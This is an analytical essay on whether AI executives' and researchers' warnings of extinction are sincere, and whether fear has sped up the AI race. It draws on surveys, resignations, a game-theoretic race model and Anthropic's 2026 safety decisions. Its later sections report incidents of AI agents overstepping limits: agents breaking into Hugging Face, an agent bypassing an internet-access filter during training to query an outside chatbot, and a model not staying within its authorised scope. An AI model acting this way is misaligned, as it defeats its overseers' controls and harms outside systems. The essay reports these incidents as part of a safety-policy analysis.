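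The survey question combines two outcomes. A respondent who expects people to survive as the permanent dependants of machines gives the same answer as one who expects everybody to die, so the survey doesn't show that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction. The answers also depend heavily on phrasing. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098. If phrasing can shift their forecasts by 56 years, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe probably aren't carefully worked out either, though their worry may still be sincere.

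A bigger problem is that researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. The response rate was 10 percent, compared with 15 percent in 2023 according to AI Impacts. Self-selected groups can differ widely from the profession, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case. People who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of 50.5 percent before it began, in answer to a slightly altered version of the same question, while researchers in the 2023 survey averaged 16.2 percent.

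How much could this matter for the survey? In the discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 round, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, asked critics to put a size on the bias, and supposed for the sake of argument that worried researchers were three times as likely to reply. If a share *p* of all researchers would give 10 percent or more, and they are *k* times as likely to reply as the rest, their share among the replies is

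*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

If *k* = 3, *p* must be about 26 percent to produce the 2024 survey's 51 percent. Even if *k* = 10, which seems high, *p* must be about 9 percent. So selection could make a minority view look like a majority view, but it would have to be enormous to do that for a view that almost nobody holds.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked the 2023 round for this kind of bias and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. This is reassuring about the groups they could compare, but nobody knows the opinions of those who didn't reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method by comparing it with another large survey of researchers, which had a response rate of 4 percent. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the questions and to the organisers'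 links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long treated AI as a threat to humanity.

AI Impacts thinks its sample under-represents researchers at frontier developers, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it drew on. The result therefore depends less on people with shares in OpenAI or Anthropic than it would with a representative sample. Professors of machine learning still have some stake, because they gain grants and attention when the public thinks their field is momentous, but it is much smaller than a founder's.

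Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best known on this side. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun. In September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton said that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed a reasonable estimate, but that nobody knows how to estimate it. Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". Alexander counts both as unaffiliated with any big AI company, though Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he left so that he could speak freely. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and does not share their worry.

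Other outsiders aren't worried about extinction either. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to disproof, and she compared claims that aren't to a religious argument. In the same article, Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubted that an AI system could get a lethal virus made, since the sequence, temperature and order of assembly all have to be right. They may be correct about the danger, but many other people with no product to promote say they are afraid, and that is enough for the test of sincerity.

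### What Coxon and others gave up

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He was 27, had studied mathematics, and had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data.

Coxon's resignation cost him money. Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. By Spence's test, that loss is a sign of sincerity only if it is more than a pretender would give up for the attention, and the attention was worth a lot, since the post announcing his departure drew more than 100 million views. But a man who wanted only fame could have waited two months,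 collected his shares and then posted the same message, so the timing of his departure is better evidence of sincerity than the money he lost. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI. It is hard to say whether he stands to gain from that, because his warning might raise the value of those shares by making AI look powerful or lower it by bringing on restrictions.

Some people on the political right accused Coxon of being a plant meant to scare lawmakers into clamping down on AI. The *Washington Post* said the accusers had little evidence, in a passage quoted by the blogger Althouse (2026) in *I’m real and these are my real beliefs*. Coxon's comments to reporters about Anthropic, his former employer, also make it unlikely that he was part of anybody's campaign. He said he had never seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with rivals and had found its efforts sincere. His complaint was that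 no company can build AI systems responsibly while all of them are racing.

Coxon's sacrifice is direct evidence of his own beliefs, not those of chief executives, but he also described how executives talk when no reporter is present. He wrote that they choose their words "to sound sensible" in public but express fear in private. An employee at one of the leading companies had earlier told Lovely that, after many private conversations, the concern usually seemed genuine. If the fear were an act, people should drop it in private. Both insiders report the opposite, though two people, one of them anonymous, are thin evidence about a whole industry.

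Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's team studying how to keep AI systems acting as people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stresses that Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years was a personal view, and that he considers the risk from today's models low. Hubinger also wrote that researchers have no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system under control and are not clearly on track to find one. He kept his job, so he has lost much less by speaking out than Coxon did. But his statement would be strange advertising, because it raises the most serious objection to Anthropic's work and admits that Anthropic can't answer it.

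Before Coxon, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he risked losing about $2 million in shares. Christiano had left in 2021 to found a safety non-profit. Two days after Coxon's post, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

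Later in the autumn, more insiders appeared in filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. It spoke to current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has released twelve of its 22 recordings. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half, and that Neel Nanda of DeepMind puts it at 10 percent or more, which he calls absurdly high. The organisers admit that they found people through their own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. The interviews show that some well-placed people say this on camera, but not how common the view is.

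### Companies that play the danger down

Lovely starts with the companies that have made the most money and argues that if talk of extinction helped technology firms in general, their chief executives would use it. With few exceptions, they don't. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped in 2018. In June 2023, days after the extinction statement, Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* that he was not at all worried about the arrival of machines as capable as people, although his chief technology officer had signed the statement.

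Jensen Huang's position is the hardest to reconcile with the sales theory. His company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips that developers use to train AI, so he gains from excitement about any company's model. Yet when a *New Yorker* writer brought up the danger in 2023, Huang compared AI to a microwave oven and said that he had never worried about it. Mistral, the French developer, doesn't build its public message around extinction either. The split persisted through the alarm of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slower pace, while Zuckerberg and Huang argued against a broad slowdown.

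This is evidence against the idea that warning of doom is profitable for AI companies in general, but weaker evidence against the idea that it suits a few of them. Meta has released models that anyone can download, which would look reckless if people believed such models could end the world. Anthropic has built its reputation on being careful, and that reputation is worth more if customers think AI is dangerous. A start-up that needs billions from investors may also gain more from sounding powerful than a company like Microsoft, which is already known to be powerful. Each chief executive could therefore be saying whatever suits his own business.

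But self-interest could explain the reassurances at least as well as the warnings. Huang would lose sales if governments limited the training of large models, and LeCun has a company to run. A reader who discounts Amodei's views because of his shares should discount Huang's and LeCun's too. That leaves the researchers without large holdings, and in the AI Impacts survey about half of those who replied gave the worst outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

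### Honest belief that happens to pay

The better critics don't accuse anyone of lying. Philip Ball argues in Prospect that the technology giants spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations the rest of us can't understand, so successfully that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". People readily believe what suits them, and an engineer who thinks he is handling the most dangerous technology in history can also think he is one of the most important people alive.

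However, the thought that one's work may kill one's children does not seem comfortable. People can bear it because they also believe that the work should go on and that their own employer should do it. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave DeepMind if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risk. He may be right, but this is also a very convenient belief for anyone who wants to keep an interesting job. When the interviewers raised the subject of marketing, his colleague Mary Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious because a lab pays her.

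Resignations offer a rough test of the two beliefs. If people hold them because they are convenient, both should fade once the job has gone. Coxon and Kokotajlo remained afraid after they left, but they gave up the idea that they should help a leading company build the technology they feared. Irving, too, now says that companies exaggerate how far they depend on each other's agreement and could simply stop. So motivated belief looks like a better explanation of why people stay than of why they are frightened. The test is biased, because someone who quits and stops worrying has no reason to announce it. Khlaaf may be closer to that case, though she evidently speaks up.

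The industry may instead have filled with people who believe the warnings because it attracts and rewards them, without anyone deceiving themselves or others. Coxon, for example, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He reported that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well, whereas many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized" them. We would expect this difference if worried engineers choose the company that talks most about the worry.

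Testing for selection requires comparing insiders with outsiders. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and Krueger also runs a non-profit that campaigns on such risks. Still, the difference goes against Alexander's claim that people inside the companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than anyone else. Together with the AI Impacts survey, it suggests that selection makes the companies' staff more extreme than their profession but is not the source of the fear. It is harder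 to know whether investors select founders in the same way, since that would require comparing the founders they funded with the ones they turned away.

Critics can also doubt that the outsiders are independent, because they and the insiders belong to the same small circle. Amodei was arguing with Yudkowsky in 2013, and Altman wrote his blog post the year after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Christiano, whom Alexander lists among those who left to raise the alarm, was the only other member of Amodei's safety team at OpenAI and wrote a well-known paper with him. Ten people who learned the same argument from one another are not ten independent sources. This weakens expert opinion as evidence that the danger is real, but it does little to show that anyone is pretending, because people can feel a fear they learned from friends as strongly as one they came to themselves.

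The last reply is that a speaker can believe in many dangers and talk mainly about the one that makes him look important. For researchers, there is some evidence against this. The worries that came up most often in the interviews by Field and colleagues were the concentration of power and rapid progress behind closed doors, neither of which makes the companies look good. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, in which most respondents placed the main risks in how people might use AI and in how its spread affects society.

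For chief executives the suspicion is harder to dismiss. Ball's list of harms includes the theft of intellectual property, the energy that data centres consume and the badly hidden human labour behind training data. Even an executive who honestly fears extinction has strong commercial reasons to leave these out of a speech, and neither his 2015 blog posts nor his employees' resignations would show that he had done so. Checking would mean going through executives' speeches and testimony and counting how often they bring up each kind of harm without being asked.

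## Has fear of dangerous AI sped up the race to build it?

The heads of several AI companies justify building a technology they fear by saying that someone will build it anyway and that they would be more careful than others. Even if everyone who makes this argument is honest, it can speed up the race, because it can persuade people who fear AI to start companies they would not otherwise have started.

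The argument also depends on a new developer not making the existing ones hurry, an assumption its supporters seldom state. A careful company that brings the technology forward by two years, or frightens its rivals into cutting their tests short, may leave everyone worse off even if its own product is safe.

The premise that someone will build it anyway has some support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas) in 37 countries. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of them. But very few of those programmes could pay for a frontier model, and it matters a lot whether someone else would build it two years later or thirty.

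### The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

People who worried about AI helped to pay for one of the first companies that tried to build general AI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010, when few investors would fund such research. The following year, Legg told an interviewer that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* that Hassabis and Legg met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute had helped to set up, and that Thiel became one of their first backers.

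DeepMind would probably have existed without the fear of dangerous AI, though it might have started later or with less money. Hassabis had designed computer games as a teenager and earned a doctorate in neuroscience, and he wanted to build thinking machines whether or not they were dangerous. By the time Google bought the company in 2014, neural networks were already very good at recognising images, and large companies were competing to hire the people who understood them.

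Fear played a much bigger part in the founding of OpenAI, as the founders' emails show. They became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up fund Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he proposed that the new laboratory should aim to create the first general AI, with safety as a basic requirement, and Musk agreed.

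In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues to pay whatever it took to hire the best researchers, because otherwise DeepMind would beat them. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". These emails may not be typical, because the parties to a lawsuit chose which ones to put before the court. But the founders wrote them in private, years before they had a product to sell, and the emails show fear of a rival leading directly to higher spending.

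Without that fear, OpenAI would probably not have existed in a similar form, since it was Musk's main reason for giving the money. Large language models would still have arrived. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017, and Google had a chatbot before ChatGPT. But it was in no hurry to release it, and its managers declared a "code red" only after ChatGPT succeeded. Without OpenAI, the public would probably have got its first popular chatbot later, perhaps by a year or several years. Nobody knows exactly how much later, but of the three foundings, OpenAI's is the clearest case of fear speeding up AI development.

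Anthropic's founders already worked at a frontier developer. According to Mint, all seven left OpenAI to build a company that more clearly put safety first. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research and had helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 (The Singju Post, *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). If he and his colleagues had not been afraid, they would probably have stayed at OpenAI and built much the same models. Their fear therefore did more to split the people doing this work between two competing companies than to increase their number.

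In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top" and denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He argues that a company that behaves responsibly attracts good staff, and that its rivals then copy it to avoid losing recruits. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. But he admits that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

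The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that other companies copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices. If Anthropic's standards are still far too low, as he thinks, the better practices don't make up for the added speed. Anthropic does appear to have held back at first. It had a working version of Claude in summer 2022 but did not release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that four years later several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, and that some argued it had pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

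### A model of two teams in a race

Whether another careful competitor makes a race safer depends on how the others respond. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with a small mathematical model. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so a team can gain speed by reducing safety. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

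A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, meaning how much the team minds losing to that rival. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. If the follower lets the leader win at safety *s*, the follower can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. To win instead, it has to make up for the leader's advantage by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and victory is then worth just under *s* − Δ to it, because that is the chance that its AI works. The follower therefore overtakes only if

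*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

So the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result but explain it in one sentence and leave out most of these steps.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.25, which means a 75 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.2, the same lead is enough for full safety. The follower could still overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8, but it already values the leader's safe victory at 0.8, so it would gain nothing.

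In the paper, each team draws its capability at random between 0 and some maximum, so the size of the lead depends on luck. When the maximum is 1, the paper's formula gives the following chances of disaster.

| Enmity | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19% | 26% | 39% |
| 0.8 | 59% | 69% | 79% |

Adding a third team makes the race more dangerous, regardless of how hostile it is to the others, because the two best teams are then likely to be closer together. Hostility between teams matters much more than the number of teams, so five teams that hardly mind losing to each other are safer than two that mind a great deal.

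Knowing how capable the teams are can also make the race more dangerous. In the model, two teams with enmity of 0.8 face a 59 percent chance of disaster when both teams' capabilities are known. If neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses safety of 0.625 and the chance falls to 37.5 percent, because a team that doesn't know a rival is close behind has less reason to reduce safety.

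These results depend on the strong assumptions that all teams feel the same enmity, that only the winner's safety matters, and that each team chooses its best response to the others. In the model, no team can join or leave the race or make an agreement. Greater skill helps a team finish sooner but doesn't make its AI safer at a given level of precaution. Nobody can measure a real company's enmity or safety on the model's scales, so the model can show the direction of a change's effect but can't produce a forecast.

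### What fear does in the model

Portraying a rival as a villain raises enmity, which in the model can reduce safety but never improves it. Musk's fear of DeepMind fits this pattern, as does Amodei's insistence that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", whether or not he is right about those states.

A warning about a danger common to everyone could instead make the race safer. The teams in the model already know exactly how dangerous it is to skimp on safety, so they would learn nothing from such a warning, but real teams may underestimate the danger. Suppose we add to the model that both teams think skimping is only four-fifths as dangerous as it is. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.2, the leader then chooses safety of 0.75 instead of 1, because the follower is more willing to gamble. A warning that corrected the mistake would bring the leader's safety back to 1.

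The same warning can also convince people outside the race that the technology is powerful enough to be worth building, and each new team adds to the danger. Altman responded to both kinds of fear in 2015. In February he wrote on his blog about a danger to all of humanity, and in May he proposed another laboratory because he did not want Google to finish first. Stories about a rival whose win would be catastrophic therefore raise the risk more clearly than stories about a shared danger, which can raise or lower it.

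An experiment supports part of this picture. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Their willingness to take risks did not fully explain this pattern. The stakes in a game are far lower than those for a real company, but the result suggests that a team that understands the danger may still cut corners because it is behind.

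People who think their own side should race often describe the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, mainly because the other side reacts. If racing makes an opponent more likely to race, a government or company that races can't take its opponent's behaviour as given, and it may end up in a more dangerous contest with no larger lead. The argument that "someone will build it anyway" has the same weakness, since the speaker's own decision affects how quickly someone else builds it.

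### Talking about a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguish the dangers of talking about a race, of actually racing, and of the winner having too much power. The dangers of an actual race include skimping on safety and a greater risk of conflict. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes people feel insecure, encourages them to see foreign researchers as enemies, and makes it harder to discuss calmly what AI is for. It may also lead governments and companies to start a real one.

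The Manhattan Project, which Altman took as his model, shows how this can happen. Physicists urged the American government to build an atomic bomb because they were afraid that Germany would build one first. Their fear was sincere and, given what they knew, reasonable. Germany had given up any serious attempt by 1942, and Allied investigators found this out in late 1944. The Americans carried on, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project because the original reason for it had gone.

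Racing also makes such mistakes harder to correct. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing encourages secrecy, which hampers public debate, and would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Secrecy has a mixed effect in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where not knowing a rival's strength can make everyone safer. But in practice, a company that knows little about its rival may assume the worst.

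Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh recommend describing AI as a shared project with shared dangers. Altman and Amodei moved in this direction in September 2026 when they called for a slower pace. But Amodei still excludes authoritarian states, so he shows little enmity towards OpenAI but a lot towards China.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Events in 2026 offer some evidence on whether fear of AI or fear of rivals influences companies more. Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a promise to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic removed that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

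The new rule resembles the behaviour of the leader in the model, who can take more safety precautions when its lead is bigger. But Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for a pause may seldom be met, least of all when competition is fiercest and developers are most tempted to cut corners.

This is good evidence that competition weakened a safety commitment. It is less clear that fear was responsible, because a company that cared only about revenue would have made the same change. Either way, Anthropic lost only some goodwill by removing the promise, and freed itself from an obligation that might have become very expensive.

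The revised policy relies more on published risk reports. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

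METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" seemed to her to have been crossed already. That was her own reading of the policy, but it shows that a company and a well-informed outsider can disagree about whether a warning threshold has been reached, and under the new arrangement the company decides.

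### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in the summer and autumn. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

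In September, another agent bypassed a filter on its internet access during training and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, covering training, evaluation and all tool use, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

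OpenAI lost training time to these pauses and, in the last case, a product. But a company whose software is attacking other people's computers has to act to avoid lawsuits and angry customers, even if its managers never think about extinction. So the pauses show that OpenAI will slow down after an accident, but they are much weaker evidence about whether fear of a future catastrophe would slow it down beforehand.

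Anthropic also had accidents. It stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Anthropic's decision to keep the Mythos model from the public was different because it came before any such accident had become public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei, who wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the strongest example of restraint by either company in 2026. Anthropic gave up sales and some of its lead for four months, though selected partners got access from the spring and the estimate of what it lost is Amodei's own.

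### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. He said no accident had prompted the decision. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders.

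Amodei argued that a six-week delay is substantial, even if it sounds short, because American companies are so close together and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay would use up half of a three-month lead over a rival. Anthropic also promised to extend it if the company isn't satisfied by January.

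Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer who has used Claude for years, raises the good objection that Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay. No outsider saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. The blog also found that Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October before its stock-market listing, that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month".

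As the blog concedes, the prospectus makes the delay more believable, because a company can face legal action for making a false statement to investors. The prospectus also weakens the idea that Anthropic invented the delay for the essay. The cost of the delay remains uncertain. Existing products stayed on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so customers won't notice anything until the delayed model would have reached them.

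The transfer of staff may be the bigger sacrifice. People who could have made the next model more capable will work on something else, and Amodei said the first group would do so indefinitely. Some of that work would be worth doing for purely commercial reasons. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which any company with valuable secrets would want to do.

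Other commitments from the same month have so far required companies to give up almost nothing. At the stock-market listing on 19 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times. He gave no test for whether the company had kept its word. On 30 November OpenAI said that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other frontier developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the statement had no threshold, timetable or enforcer.

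Anthropic also said that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research to make later models more capable. This is more specific, and much shorter than the wait Amodei wants lawmakers to require of every frontier developer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so small that he can hardly describe it. If six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, as he supposes, the waits would total 84 days, which is very little time to solve problems that researchers have failed to solve for years. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the wait.

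### How fast Anthropic has been moving

METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They found that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the rate on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times as high, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change.

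According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. METR thought the pace could have increased by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress during the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to Anthropic employees' claims that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, because the claims came from casual polls on the company's messaging system.

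Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. That worry is reasonable in a race, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same explanation.

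The METR finding is evidence against the idea that people who fear AI build it slowly, but it isn't evidence that their fear caused the acceleration, since a company run by people without that fear would also use AI to speed up its research. Showing that fear was the cause would require comparing Anthropic with an equally well-funded developer that doesn't worry about catastrophe, and no other frontier developer has opened its data in the same way.

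METR finished its work before the six-week delay became a public issue, so that work can't show how much the delay matters. As a rough estimate, a company moving at double its old pace makes 104 weeks' worth of progress at the old pace in a year, and would still make 92 if it stopped all work for six weeks. Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of one model and continuing its other research, so it will probably lose less than 12 weeks' worth.

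Amodei made a similar comparison to CNBC on the day of the listing, Mint reported. He said that building AI with the help of AI was like being able to drive at 200 miles an hour after driving at 60, and that Anthropic had chosen to drive at perhaps 90 and spend the rest on safety. By those figures, the company is moving at less than half the speed it could, but 50% faster than before.

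## Do danger warnings bring in customers and investors?

Amodei made that comparison on the first day of trading in Anthropic's shares, after the largest stock-market listing on record. Investors had just paid $81 billion for part of a company whose founders say that AI could kill everyone. But Anthropic also had fast-growing revenue and some of the most capable models in the world, which would have attracted investors even if nobody at the company had ever mentioned extinction. The share sale therefore doesn't show that the warnings brought in investors.

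Developers often warn about a model's dangers when they announce it, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Customers and investors then learn about the model's dangers and abilities together, which makes it hard to tell which they are responding to.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs in plausible prose. It published a small version but withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), citing "concerns about malicious applications". It said people might use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or automate the production of spam and abuse. OpenAI did not claim that GPT-2 might escape anyone's control. It described the decision as an experiment and hoped it would get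 other researchers to discuss when to withhold their own work.

OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Two researchers from Brown University had already released their own copy in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. So the delay kept a model of this size from the public for about six months, during which most outsiders couldn't check the original warning.

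As mentioned earlier, Olson thinks the episode produced only curiosity about OpenAI. It can't have brought in many customers, because OpenAI had no commercial product until the following year. Microsoft did invest $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after the announcement. But OpenAI had set up a profit-making arm in March so that it could take such money, and Microsoft wanted a major AI laboratory to use its cloud service. GPT-2 was also a better language model than anything the public had seen. Any of these could explain the investment without the warning.

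### Claude Mythos Preview

The public first heard about Mythos through a leaked Anthropic blog post. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the leak resulted from human error and a badly configured publishing system. In the post, Anthropic predicted a wave of models that could exploit weaknesses in software "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". The leak is slight evidence against the idea that Anthropic stage-managed the initial alarm, though the company had evidently written the post for publication.

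Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, the scheme for repairing software before a wider release. It argued that other developers, some perhaps less committed to safe use, would soon have models with the same abilities, and that the results for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to groups that work on open-source security.

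These gifts would be a good way to find customers, though an odd way to make quick money. A bank that spends months checking its systems with a free model learns how to use it and may pay for the next one. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, since a company usually charges more for computing than it pays. The partners' names also made the warning more credible than Anthropic could have made it alone. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom weren't disinterested partners, since they have large business deals with Anthropic.

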